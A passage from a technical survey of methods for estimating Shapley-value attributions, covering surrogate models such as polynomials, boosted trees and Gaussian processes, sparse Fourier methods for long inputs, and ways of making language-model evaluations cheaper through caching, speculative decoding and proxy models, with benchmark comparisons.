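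Pair terms are unnecessary if the sample consists of complementary pairs of coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired KernelSHAP then gives exactly the same estimates as a polynomial with every pair term, provided the sample is large enough to determine that polynomial. This holds for any value function, including those with larger interactions. With paired sampling, PolySHAP therefore improves on KernelSHAP only once it includes triples. Including triples gave the best results on five tabular data sets with 8 to 30 players. With 60 or more players the gains were smaller, because the limit of at most 20,000 evaluations was enough to fit only a few of the possible triples.

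### The odd part of the value function

Pairing absorbs the pair terms because Shapley values depend only on the odd part of the value function, which, as before, is half the difference between a coalition's value and its complement's. For "not bad film", the odd values are:

| Coalition | Value | Complement | Complement's value | Odd value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | not bad film | 2 | −1 |
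| not | −1 | bad film | −4 | 1.5 |
| bad | −4 | not film | −1 | −1.5 |
| film | 0 | not bad | 2 | −1 |

The four complements have the same odd values with the opposite sign. An additive function fits all eight odd values. Its value is −1 for the empty coalition. Adding "not" raises it to 1.5, a coefficient of 2.5. Adding "bad" instead lowers it to −1.5, a coefficient of −0.5, and adding "film" leaves it at −1, a coefficient of 0. For "not bad" the function gives −1 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 1, which matches the odd value. No additive function fits the original values, because "not" and "bad" interact, but in the odd values that interaction is included in the two words' coefficients.

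The *Fourier basis* shows why this works for any pair. It assigns each group of players $T$ the function

$$\chi_T(S) = (-1)^{|S \cap T|},$$

which is 1 if $S$ contains an even number of the members of $T$ and −1 if it contains an odd number. Swapping $S$ for its complement changes the sign of $\chi_T$ only if $T$ has an odd number of members. Terms for one, three or five players therefore make up the odd part of $v$, and terms for two or four players belong to the even part. Any value function is a weighted sum of these terms. For the example it is

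$$v = -0.75 - 1.25\,\chi_{\text{not}} + 0.25\,\chi_{\text{bad}} + 1.75\,\chi_{\text{not, bad}}.$$

If $\beta_T$ is the weight of $\chi_T$, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\; |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|},$$

so "not" gets −2 × −1.25 = 2.5 and "bad" gets −2 × 0.25 = −0.5. The pair's weight of 1.75 plays no role.

In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli and colleagues prove that a regression on paired samples splits into two fits, one to the odd part and one to the even part. Adding all the pairs to a surrogate of single players, or all the groups of four to a surrogate that stops at triples, changes only the even fit and does not change the Shapley values. A surrogate can therefore omit all groups of even size. With 100 players, however, there are still 161,700 triples, so the user needs a way to find the few that matter.

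### Decision trees and the correction for their errors

A decision tree finds interactions from the data, without a list of candidates. A tree for "not bad film" could first check whether "bad" is present, then whether "not" is, and so end in one of four leaves, each with its own prediction. Suppose a leaf predicts $c$ for coalitions that contain $r$ particular players and lack $l$ others, and every other coalition gets 0 from it. Its Shapley values are

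$$c\,\frac{(r-1)!\;l!}{(r+l)!} \quad\text{for each required player}, \qquad -c\,\frac{r!\;(l-1)!}{(r+l)!} \quad\text{for each excluded player}.$$

The fractions are the probabilities that, in a random order, the player enters at the moment that switches the leaf on or off. By additivity, the scores for the whole tree are the sums over its leaves:

| Leaf | Prediction | not | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
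| Neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Not" without "bad" | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Bad" without "not" | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Both words | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **2.5** | **−0.5** |

In practice, the surrogate is a sum of many small gradient-boosted trees, each new one fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The same sum over leaves works for the whole set of trees.

Boosted trees rarely match the value function exactly, and the projection argument that protects polynomials doesn't apply to them. Their Shapley values can stay wrong however many coalitions the user evaluates. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, correct for this with a method called Regression MSR. For any surrogate $f$, additivity gives

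$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f).$$

The first term comes exactly from the trees. The second is the Shapley value of the surrogate's error, which Regression MSR estimates from the sampled coalitions by

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{S} \bigl[v(S) - f(S)\bigr]\,\frac{a_i(S)}{D(S)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of sampled coalitions, $D(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$, and $a_i(S)$ is the weight of $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula for player $i$, which is positive if $S$ contains $i$ and negative otherwise. This is the MSR estimator, which did badly on its own in the benchmarks because its noise grows with the size of the values. The errors of a good surrogate are small, so applying the estimator to them produces less noise.

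Suppose $f$ has learned −1 for "not" and −4 for "bad" but missed their interaction. Its Shapley values are then −1, −4 and 0. The error $v - f$ is 7 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley values are 3.5, 3.5 and 0. Adding the two sets of values gives 2.5, −0.5 and 0.

Trees closely fit the coalitions they are trained on, so their errors on those coalitions are smaller than on new ones, and a correction based on those errors is too weak. Regression MSR therefore splits the sampled coalitions into ten parts, fits the trees to nine, measures their errors on the tenth, repeats this for each part, and averages the results. This makes the estimate unbiased without further evaluations of the model. Using all the samples both to fit the trees and to measure their errors ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but the estimate's error was typically 1.8 times as large.

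With 40 evaluations per player, the tree version's average squared error over eight tabular data sets was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. Some of that advantage arose because Witter and colleagues explained random forests, which are made of trees and so suit a tree surrogate, on the four data sets with 30 or more features. They explained neural networks on the other four, where the tree version's error was 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on Adult and about 3 times lower on Forest Fires and Bike Sharing, but 1.5 times higher on Real Estate. The trees also need enough data to learn from, and they did worse than KernelSHAP when given few evaluations.

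In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) extend the method to scores for pairs and larger groups of players, and call the result ProxySHAP. The correction is less useful for these groups. With $n$ players, their bound on its variance grows with $\log n$ for single players, but with $n$ for pairs and $n^2$ for triples. They recommend the correction for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of evaluations is far above $n^{k-1}$ for groups of $k$.

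They also report that the correction made ProxySHAP take about ten times as long on CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption matches an image, without improving the explanations. The players were image patches and caption tokens, 60 to 72 in all, and the budgets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 model calls for each of 200 image–caption pairs. These explanations scored pairs of players, using Banzhaf weights. For ordinary single-player scores, Thies and colleagues found that the correction reliably helps. Tuning the trees' settings also reduced the error substantially, though the tuning takes a lot of computation.

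### Using trees to choose the terms of a polynomial

OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues built on the odd-part result, uses trees to find promising interactions and a polynomial to compute the scores:

1. Evaluate $m$ coalitions in complementary pairs.
2. Fit boosted trees to the results and rewrite the trees as a sum of Fourier terms.
3. Keep the largest terms for three, five or more players (odd numbers only), up to a total of $m/10$ terms including the single players.
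4. Fit these terms to the odd values by weighted regression, and compute the Shapley values from the coefficients.

OddSHAP's last step is the same kind of regression as PolySHAP's, so the scores become exact as the sample approaches all coalitions. Errors in the trees affect only which terms the regression includes. With fewer than ten evaluations per player, there isn't enough data for the regression, so OddSHAP returns the trees' own Shapley values.

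The table compares the surrogates at about 100 evaluations per player. Each figure is a surrogate's mean squared error divided by the error of Leverage SHAP, which fits an additive surrogate, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Task | Players | Model explained | PolySHAP with triples | Trees, no correction | Regression MSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | DistilBERT | 1.0 | 4.7 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
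| Images | 16 | Vision transformer | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Estate | 15 | Boosted trees | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Cancer | 30 | Boosted trees | 1.3 | 13 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| NHANES | 79 | Boosted trees | – | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime | 101 | Boosted trees | – | 7.1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The largest improvements are all on tabular data, where the explained model consists of trees. On the two neural networks, the best method reduces the error by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5. This is still useful, because achieving the same reduction through more random sampling would take roughly that many times as many evaluations. Triples by themselves didn't help on either network.

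One reason may be that interactions in neural networks involve more players. The same benchmark included a method that assumes no interactions among five or more players. It did well on most of the tree models, but on DistilBERT its error was 35 times OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues then estimated the strength of these larger interactions and confirmed that they were negligible in the trees but remained active in the deep networks.

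The language and vision games are also small. The film reviews are excerpts of 14 tokens, and the images have 16 patches. Evaluating all 16,384 coalitions of 14 players would take 27 minutes at 0.1 seconds each, so these games don't need an estimator. The benchmarks use small games because they need exact values for comparison. The games with 60 or more players are all tabular or synthetic, and none resembles a prompt with a hundred sentences. Witter is also a co-author of the papers on PolySHAP, Regression MSR, ProxySHAP, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG, several of which share test games, so their results are not independent confirmations of one another.

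### Finding a few interactions in a long input

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) designed the Spectral Explainer (*SPEX*) to score interactions in long inputs. They say it works for about 1,000 players, whereas earlier methods work for only about 20. It assumes *sparsity*, meaning that only a few of the possible interactions have a large effect. A value function with 1,000 players has $2^{1000}$ Fourier weights, but if nearly all are close to zero, a sparse Fourier transform can find the large ones from a manageable number of evaluations.

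The general technique starts with ten random groups of players, each treated as a switch. Flipping a switch removes the group's players who are present and adds those who are absent. The ten switches have 1,024 settings, each of which gives a coalition to evaluate. Flipping a switch changes the sign of the term $\chi_T$ if the switch's group contains an odd number of the members of $T$, and otherwise leaves the term unchanged. Each term therefore has a signature that records which of the ten switches change its sign, and adding and subtracting the 1,024 coalition values in the right pattern isolates the terms with a given signature. If only a few terms are large, most of them will not share a signature with another large term.

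To find out which players are in $T$, the method flips another set of players in all 1,024 coalitions and re-evaluates the coalitions. If the isolated term changes sign, $T$ has an odd number of members in that set. There are 166 million ways to choose three players from 1,000, so identifying a triple takes at least 28 such tests. With ten switches, that comes to about 30,000 evaluations, or 50 minutes at 0.1 seconds each. Choosing the sets to flip resembles the telecommunications problem of locating a few wrong bits in a long message, and SPEX borrows a decoding algorithm from that field.

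Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three data sets of long texts that require a language model to combine several parts of the input. On large inputs, SPEX reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each player a single score. On the HotpotQA questions, the interactions it found agreed with human annotations. SPEX needs only the model's outputs, so the researchers could also apply it to GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public.

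A sparse surrogate can reconstruct the value function faithfully and still give inaccurate Shapley values, for example when a text repeats the same information. Suppose ten sentences of a document all state the answer to a question, and the value is 1 if at least one of them is present. In Fourier form, this function has a constant of almost 1 and 1,023 other terms, each with a coefficient of magnitude 1/1,024. A method that keeps only the large terms would keep just the constant and predict almost 1 for every combination of sentences. The reconstruction looks nearly perfect because only the prediction for the empty combination is far off. But it gives each sentence a Shapley value of 0, when the correct value is 1/10.

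ProxySPEX, a successor to SPEX, fits boosted trees to the evaluated coalitions, converts the trees into Fourier terms and keeps the largest. OddSHAP uses it to choose interactions. According to Witter and colleagues, ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to five evaluations per player and less accurate with more. For 1,000 players, five evaluations each take about eight minutes at 0.1 seconds per evaluation, so this range matters most for long prompts. With larger budgets, ProxySPEX is at a disadvantage because it does not correct the trees' errors, which remain in its scores. The uncorrected trees in the table above are equivalent to ProxySPEX with all its Fourier terms, and at 100 evaluations per player their error on the film reviews is nearly five times that of Leverage SHAP.

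Converting the trees is also slow, because the work for each tree grows as $4^L$ with its depth $L$, reaching about a million steps at a depth of ten. Thies and colleagues avoid the conversion by reading the interactions directly from the leaves, which was orders of magnitude faster. On games with more than 1,000 features, ProxySHAP was faster than ProxySPEX and scored pairs of features more accurately.

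### Choosing the next coalition from the results so far

All of these methods choose their coalitions without using earlier results, so the sample will include many that differ only in whether they include "film", even if the first few evaluations suggest that it has no effect. ShaplEIG instead uses the results so far to decide what to evaluate next. Rundel and colleagues describe it as the starting point for their own ShapleyOG.

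Its surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every unevaluated coalition. The process assigns each player $j$ a factor $b_j$ between 0 and 1, and assumes that the correlation between the values of two coalitions is the product of the factors of the players that belong to only one of them. ShaplEIG learns these factors from the data. Suppose they are 0.5 for "not", 0.4 for "bad" and 0.99 for "film". Then the correlation between "not" and "not film" is 0.99, so evaluating both adds little information over evaluating one. The correlation between "not" and "bad" is only 0.2.

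Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, so the Gaussian process also gives an estimate and an error bar for each of them. ShaplEIG scores each candidate coalition by its expected information gain,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v(S))}{\operatorname{Var}(v(S)) - Q(S)},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(v(S))$ is the current uncertainty about the coalition's value and $Q(S)$ is the part of it that would disappear if the Shapley values were known. A large $Q(S)$ means that the coalition's value and the Shapley values are closely linked, so evaluating that coalition should reveal a lot about them. ShaplEIG evaluates the candidate with the highest gain, updates the process and repeats.

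This can take far more computation than it saves. ShaplEIG normally refits the factors after every evaluation, and the work for each refit grows with the cube of the number of evaluations so far. One run with 2,048 evaluations took up to 23 hours. The evaluations themselves would take less than three and a half minutes at 0.1 seconds each.

ShapleyOG reduces this overhead in several ways:

- It refits the factors only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. A run of 2,048 evaluations with 101 players needs five refits, counting the first and last.
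- Between refits, it updates the information gains instead of recomputing them from scratch.
- It evaluates coalitions in complementary pairs and models only the odd part of the value function. This halves the number of data points, which makes the main matrix calculation up to eight times faster, and the resulting Shapley estimates are the same as those of the full process with the same factors.
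- It computes the covariances of the Shapley values by numerical integration, which can run in parallel. For a game with 1,024 players, an approximate version took 14 seconds per run instead of 12 minutes and selected the same coalitions. ShaplEIG's own procedure hadn't finished after 24 hours.

Across 15 games, ShapleyOG had 233 to 1,634 times less overhead than ShaplEIG and about the same accuracy on average. On the Crime data, with 101 players and 2,048 evaluations, ShapleyOG cut the overhead from 18 hours to less than a minute.

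Averaged over the games, ShapleyOG had a lower error than the fixed sampling schemes at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. Whether this saves time depends on how long the model takes per evaluation. Rundel and colleagues estimated total time by adding the measured overhead to an assumed time per evaluation. At 0.01 seconds per evaluation, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor for the same total time, as long as a few thousand evaluations were enough. With 8,192 evaluations on the larger games, its overhead was about a quarter of an hour, slightly longer than the evaluations themselves would take at 0.1 seconds each.

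A large language model is usually at or above that threshold, but the evidence for language comes from only one game, again the 14-token film reviews. ShapleyOG's average rank among seven estimators there was 2.9 with 256 evaluations and 1.7 with 8,192. On the five games with more than 20 players, all tabular, its average rank was 1.0 at every budget. Rundel and colleagues don't know which features of a game cause ShapleyOG's weaker results on some small games.

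The comparison also assumes that each evaluation takes the same time under every method. With a fixed sample, a user knows all the coalitions in advance and can run them in large batches, which is much faster per evaluation on most hardware. ShaplEIG has to wait for each result before it chooses again. ShapleyOG as published also evaluates one pair at a time, but its information gain depends on the observed values only through the factors $b_j$, which stay fixed between refits. A user could therefore have ShapleyOG select every coalition up to the next refit and run them as one batch without losing accuracy.

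## Making each model run cheaper

The masked copies of a prompt share most of their text and often lead to the same few answers, so running a model on each copy from scratch repeats a lot of work. A user can store and reuse the shared work, which usually leaves the scores unchanged, or replace the large model with a smaller one, which can change the scores.

### TextGenSHAP

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) combined several of these savings in an early complete system for explaining answers to questions about long documents. The system uses permutation sampling and generates a new answer at each step, replacing the missing text with placeholder tokens. Whenever the answer changes, the player just added gets a point for the new answer. A player's score for an answer is the average number of points it gets for that answer per permutation.

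These scores count gains but not losses, so they don't satisfy efficiency. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and adding three documents in turn produces "Röntgen", "Curie" and "Röntgen" again. In this order, the documents receive a total of two points for "Röntgen", whereas ordinary marginal contributions would add up to one.

Enouen and colleagues timed TextGenSHAP on prompts with ten documents, using 100 sampled orders and one A100 graphics processor. It took about an hour or less per example, compared with 12 to 20 hours for ordinary permutation sampling over tokens. TextGenSHAP saved part of that time by scoring whole documents first, splitting only those whose scores passed a threshold of 10% or 30%, and adding the others as blocks. The rest of the saving came from generating answers faster.

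The researchers plot the time for the hierarchy alone but don't give a figure. Counting runs gives a rough estimate of how much of the speedup comes from the hierarchy and how much from faster decoding. If the ten documents are equally long and two pass the threshold, scoring the tokens takes about a fifth as many runs. With ten sampled orders instead of 100, the whole system cut the time for T5-XXL, the larger of the two models, from about two hours to five minutes, a factor of 24. If the hierarchy supplies a factor of five, faster decoding would have to supply another factor of about five. The hierarchy may contribute more than this, since the experiments also split documents into sentences before words.

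### Checking earlier answers before generating a new one

*Speculative decoding* avoids running the model once for every generated token by guessing several tokens in advance and checking all of them in a single run. TextGenSHAP uses the answers from earlier coalitions as its guesses:

1. Store the earlier answers in a tree, so that answers with the same first tokens share a branch.
2. For a new coalition, run the decoder (the part of the model that writes the answer) once on the whole tree. An attention mask restricts each token to the tokens before it on its own branch.
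3. At each point in the tree, read off the token that the model would generate next. If these tokens lead along a branch to the end of a stored answer, that is the model's answer.
4. Otherwise, generate the answer token by token and add it to the tree.

The tree doesn't change the answers if the model always picks the most probable token, as it did in these experiments. If answers have $R$ tokens and a fraction $h$ of the coalitions lead to a stored answer, the average number of decoder runs per coalition is $1 + (1-h)R$ instead of $R$. For six-token answers and $h = 0.9$, that is 1.6 runs instead of 6.

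Short factual answers suit this method because masked copies of one question often produce the same few names and dates. Long responses would probably benefit less, since small changes to a prompt often change the response's wording somewhere, which lowers $h$. If the value function is the log-probability of a fixed response, the model doesn't generate any text, so the tree is unnecessary.

### Encoding each document once

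TextGenSHAP's other savings depend on the model's architecture. Flash Attention computes attention in blocks without storing the full table of token pairs, so memory use grows in proportion to the input's length instead of its square. This let Enouen and colleagues process up to 20,000 tokens on one graphics processor.

Some models also don't need every block. Fusion-in-Decoder, a design for answering questions from many passages, encodes each passage separately and combines them only when it writes the answer. With ten passages of equal length, 90% of the token pairs in the encoder belong to different passages, and a block-sparse version of Flash Attention skips them. Skipping these pairs doesn't change the output of a Fusion-in-Decoder model, but doing the same in a model that normally reads all the passages together would change the model being explained.

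Encoding passages separately also lets the encoder run only once per explanation. TextGenSHAP removes a passage by preventing the decoder from attending to its stored encoding. It can then process up to 100 coalitions at a time, and document-level explanations took less than ten seconds instead of several minutes. The stored encodings are exact only for removing whole passages, because removing a word changes the encoding of the passage that contains it.

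### What the faster scores did for retrieval

Enouen and colleagues used the scores to rerank passages that a search system retrieved. The table gives the area under the recall curve, which is higher when relevant passages appear earlier in the ranking.

| Ranking | Natural Questions | MIRACL, original labels | MIRACL, extended labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search system | 84.23 | 80.18 | 84.53 |
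| TextGenSHAP | 88.53 | 77.33 | 86.43 |
| Banzhaf version, keeping 10% of passages | 88.74 | 82.38 | 86.53 |
| Attention scores | 88.35 | 78.27 | 84.30 |

TextGenSHAP improved passage ranking on Natural Questions but worsened it on MIRACL when scored against the original labels. Enouen and colleagues attribute the drop to sparse labels, since people had judged only ten passages per question, and also found that some of those judgments were wrong. For "What do grasshoppers eat?", two of TextGenSHAP's top three passages were relevant but labeled "irrelevant".

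The extended labels count a passage as relevant if it contains an answer that T5-XXL gave after reading a passage that people had marked relevant. This favours a method that ranks passages by their effect on a T5 model's answers. Attention scores, which require no masked runs, did almost as well as TextGenSHAP on Natural Questions, though not on MIRACL with the extended labels.

Ten sampled orders gave 87.50 on Natural Questions, achieving about three quarters of the improvement from 100 orders. When the model answered again from the reranked passages, its accuracy score rose from 50.54 to 52.72. These results show that the estimated Shapley values are useful for search, but they don't measure how close the estimates are to the exact values.

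### AttriBoT and the reuse of prompt beginnings

Most current language models use only a decoder, which computes each token's attention keys and values at every layer from that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same text, their keys and values are identical up to the first difference, so the model can store the shared ones in a *key-value cache* and compute only the rest for the second prompt.

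Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use this to speed up leave-one-out scores based on the log-probability of the original response. Let the context consist of $n$ spans of $t$ tokens each, and let the model have $P$ parameters. Without a cache, each of the $n$ runs processes $n-1$ spans, for a total of $2Ptn(n-1)$ operations. Removing span $i$ leaves the spans before it unchanged, so with a cache the model has to process only the $n-i$ spans after it. The total becomes

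$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2Pt(n-i) = Ptn(n-1),$$

which is half as much. The measured speedup was about 1.6. One reason for the shortfall is probably that the formula leaves out the question and the response, which follow the context in AttriBoT's prompts and need processing in every run. The scores are the same apart from small rounding errors.

AttriBoT can combine caching with three approximations:

- A *proxy model* with $P'$ parameters computes the scores, using the probability it assigns to the large model's response.
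- *Proxy pruning* keeps the fraction $\alpha$ of spans that the proxy scores highest. The large model then scores these spans in a prompt without the others.
- The *hierarchy* scores groups of $H$ spans, such as paragraphs, and keeps the highest-scoring fraction $\beta$ of them. It then scores the spans of the kept groups in a prompt that contains only those groups.

The last column of the table applies the formulas to a context of 40 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, with a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter proxy. Pruning keeps ten sentences and the hierarchy keeps two paragraphs.

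| Method | Operations | Speedup in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | $2Ptn(n-1)$ | 1 |
| Caching | $Ptn(n-1)$ | 2 |
| Proxy model | $2P'tn(n-1)$ | 8.8 |
| Proxy pruning | $2Ptn\left[(\alpha^2+\tfrac{P'}{P})n-\alpha-\tfrac{P'}{P}\right]$ | 5.8 |
| Hierarchy | $2Ptn\left[(\beta^2+\tfrac{1}{H})n-\beta-1\right]$ | 3.8 |

If the number of kept spans or groups stays fixed as the context grows, the speedup approaches $P/P'$ for pruning and $H$ for the hierarchy. Savings multiply when methods are combined, so using a proxy with 1 billion parameters with this hierarchy would reduce the operations by a factor of about 260, and caching could nearly double that. In practice, AttriBoT reached speedups above 300, and scoring a response then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

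### How accurate AttriBoT's shortcuts are

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested the approximations on HotpotQA with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the large model. Its sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter proxy from the Llama family and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter proxy. A paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so opposing effects that cancel out within a paragraph seem to be rare in this kind of data.

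Correlations like these depend heavily on a few sentences with very high scores, because most sentences in a question-answering prompt hardly affect the response. They are weak evidence of agreement on the rest. Checking whether a proxy finds the few influential sentences is more informative. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter proxy ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually high scores in the large model. Pruning to those ten would leave the remaining 15% without a score from the large model.

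At a speedup of 300, AttriBoT's agreement with human labels of the important sentences was 10% lower than that of exact leave-one-out scores. This was measured by mean average precision, which is higher when the labelled sentences rank near the top. Agreement with the large model's own scores fell further, which matters more to a user who wants to explain the model's behaviour than to one looking for evidence. Even so, ContextCite needed orders of magnitude more computation to match the exact leave-one-out scores as well as AttriBoT did.

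Because leave-one-out scores miss repeated information, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel recommend removing duplicate text from the prompt before scoring it.

### Why caching helps random coalitions less

As Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) explain in *KVShareArena*, standard caching requires an exact match from the start of the prompt. A leave-one-out prompt matches the full prompt up to the missing span, which is halfway through on average. A random coalition usually differs much earlier. If it keeps each span with probability one half, the chance that it keeps all of the first $k$ spans is $2^{-k}$, and the expected number of leading spans it shares with the full prompt is

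$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 2^{-k} = 1 - 2^{-n},$$

or about one. For a prompt of 40 spans, a coalition contains 20 on average, so the cache saves about 5% of the work.

Random coalitions can also share beginnings. Suppose a user draws 1,024 coalitions and sorts them so that those with the same beginning run consecutively. The first span has only two possible patterns (present or absent), the first two spans have four, and the first three have eight, so the model can process each of these beginnings once for all the coalitions that share it. By the twelfth span, most coalitions have a beginning of their own. For 40 spans, sorting saves about 22% of the work on the context.

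Permutation sampling can save even more. Each coalition in a sampled order adds one span to the previous one, at a random place in the text. On average, half of the spans already present come before that place, and their keys and values don't change. Reusing the cache from the previous run therefore saves close to half the computation, as with leave-one-out. The runs within an order must be sequential, but the user can run several orders in parallel. All these figures count operations, and the real gain would be smaller, as it was for AttriBoT.

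Text that never changes should come first. If a prompt contains 800 tokens of fixed instructions followed by 200 tokens that vary, caching the instructions saves at least 80% of the work on the prompt. If the instructions come last, every run must process them again. Moving them to the front solves this, but the explanation then applies to the rearranged prompt, and the model may respond to it differently than to the original.

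*TabPFN-3* (2026) describes an ideal case for caching, a transformer that predicts the label of a table row after reading the training data as context. SHAP varies only the row it explains, so the model can reuse a single cached copy of the training data for every coalition. In a test with 1,024 coalitions, the speedup was several orders of magnitude, according to the technical report.

Some systems reuse a document's keys and values even when the text before it has changed. This is an approximation, because those keys and values depend on the earlier text. *KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) tested this with a 120-billion-parameter model. The model's score on questions about single scientific papers stayed at 0.42, but its score on a set of questions that require several documents fell from 0.80 to 0.50. Shi and colleagues likewise found the largest losses on questions that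 combine documents.

Reusing keys and values can also distort attribution scores. In the full prompt, a later document's keys and values can contain information from an earlier one. If a user deletes the earlier document but reuses those keys and values, some of the deleted document's influence remains, and its score may be too low.

### Storing the values of repeated coalitions

The simplest form of reuse is to store each coalition's value. Naudot and colleagues do this to preserve the Shapley efficiency property when responses are random. Storing values also saves time with a deterministic model, and *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes that it leaves the estimator unchanged.

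*CaSh* (Tang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) added such a store to several existing estimators and reduced total computation time by 8% to 29%, with no additional error. In its permutation-sampling experiments, nearly 15% of evaluations repeated an earlier coalition. Most repeats are very small or very large coalitions, because few of those exist. CaSh therefore stores only these and gives each a fixed place in memory to make lookups faster. Lookup speed hardly matters with a large language model, where a single evaluation takes far longer than searching an ordinary table.

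The savings from storing results depend mainly on the number of players. With ten documents and 100 sampled orders, about 47% of the evaluations would repeat an earlier coalition. With 1,000 tokens and 100 orders, only about 0.01% would, because there are so many possible coalitions. Storing results is therefore most useful after grouping tokens into fewer players.

### What closed interfaces permit

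Many of these techniques require control over the model. A user who has only a commercial interface to a model can't run its decoder on a tree of answers or change its attention. Storing the values of repeated coalitions works with any interface. Shi and colleagues note that commercial interfaces offer caching for inputs with identical beginnings, so a user can still benefit from putting fixed text first.

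The value function may be a bigger obstacle. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, report that most interfaces give at best the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, and that the Claude and GPT-5 families give none. A few are enough for a yes-or-no question. The value can then be the log-odds,

$$v(S) = \log p(\text{yes} \mid x_S) - \log p(\text{no} \mid x_S),$$

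as long as both tokens are on the list. Scoring a fixed response of 200 tokens requires the probability of every one of them, including any that the masked prompt has made unlikely. Without these probabilities, the user has to generate a new response for each coalition or use an open model as a proxy. The proxy needs only the text of the closed model's response.

### When a smaller model's explanation can stand for a larger one's

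AttriBoT's main results come from proxies in the same family as the large model. Proxies from other families, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, matched the large model's scores somewhat less well.

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose checking a proxy model before using it in place of the large one. They first compare explanations from both models on a sample of inputs. The proxy passes if a statistical test shows, with 99% confidence, that its explanations are at least 90% as faithful as the large model's. If it passes, they use it only for inputs on which both models give the same answer.

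With 12 models and 1,000 masked copies per explanation, the proxies kept over 90% of the faithfulness at about 11% of the cost. For KernelSHAP explanations of GPT-4o, the cost fell by an average factor of 8.9 on film-review sentences, 7.3 on short factual questions and 3.4 on exam questions. The saving was smaller on exam questions probably because small models disagree with GPT-4o more often there, which rules out the proxy. The check can take up to 50 explanations of the large model, or 50,000 queries, which Liu, Yu and colleagues say would cost over $100 with GPT-4o. It is therefore worthwhile only if there are many more inputs to explain.

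Faithfulness in this study is how well a simple function built from the scores predicts the large model's outputs on masked copies. Two sets of scores can predict those outputs about equally well and still rank the words differently. Chlenski and colleagues instead compared the scores directly. They removed one sentence at a time from 3,270 yes-or-no questions and their passages, and measured the change in the log-odds for 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The table gives $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a linear function of the other's.

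| Models compared | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.956 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.795 | 0.561 |
| Median for an open and a closed model | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Median for all pairs | 0.718 | 0.451 |

The scores agreed less than the log-odds for every pair. Much of the agreement on log-odds came from the models choosing the same answer rather than from similar confidence. When both models answered correctly, the scores agreed more closely than the log-odds. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence that two models rely on the same sentences, which is a problem for the second check that Liu, Yu and colleagues use.

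AttriBoT's correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 correspond to $r^2$ values of 0.88 and 0.77, well above most of those in the table. The difference may come from the task. A HotpotQA prompt usually has a few sentences that contain the answer, and any competent model will depend on them. For a yes-or-no question, several sentences may weigh for or against an answer, so models can differ more in which ones they depend on.

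Even models with similar internals can respond differently when a sentence is removed. Among the open models, the median $r^2$ for attention to each sentence was 0.904, but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another's leave-one-out scores. Removing a sentence also shifted the models' internal representations by similar amounts (median $r^2$ of 0.843), but whether the shift was towards "yes" or "no" was much less consistent (median of 0.201).

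Very small proxies are especially risky. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed poorly with all the others, including larger Qwen models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found a similar limit when using small models to predict how training data affects larger ones. The predictions usually correlated well, but the correlation could break down for the smallest proxies and depended strongly on the test data.

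A user who can run the large model at least a few times doesn't have to rely on the proxy's scores. AttriBoT's pruning uses the proxy only to choose which sentences to examine, and takes the final scores from the large model. The correction used in Regression MSR would also work, with the proxy in place of the trees. The user could estimate the proxy's Shapley values from thousands of proxy runs, and those of the difference between the two models' value functions from a smaller number of coalitions evaluated with both. If the models behave alike, the difference varies little and a small sample is enough. Otherwise, the second estimate will have wide error bars, from which the user can see that the proxy was a poor choice.

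## Training a network to predict Shapley values

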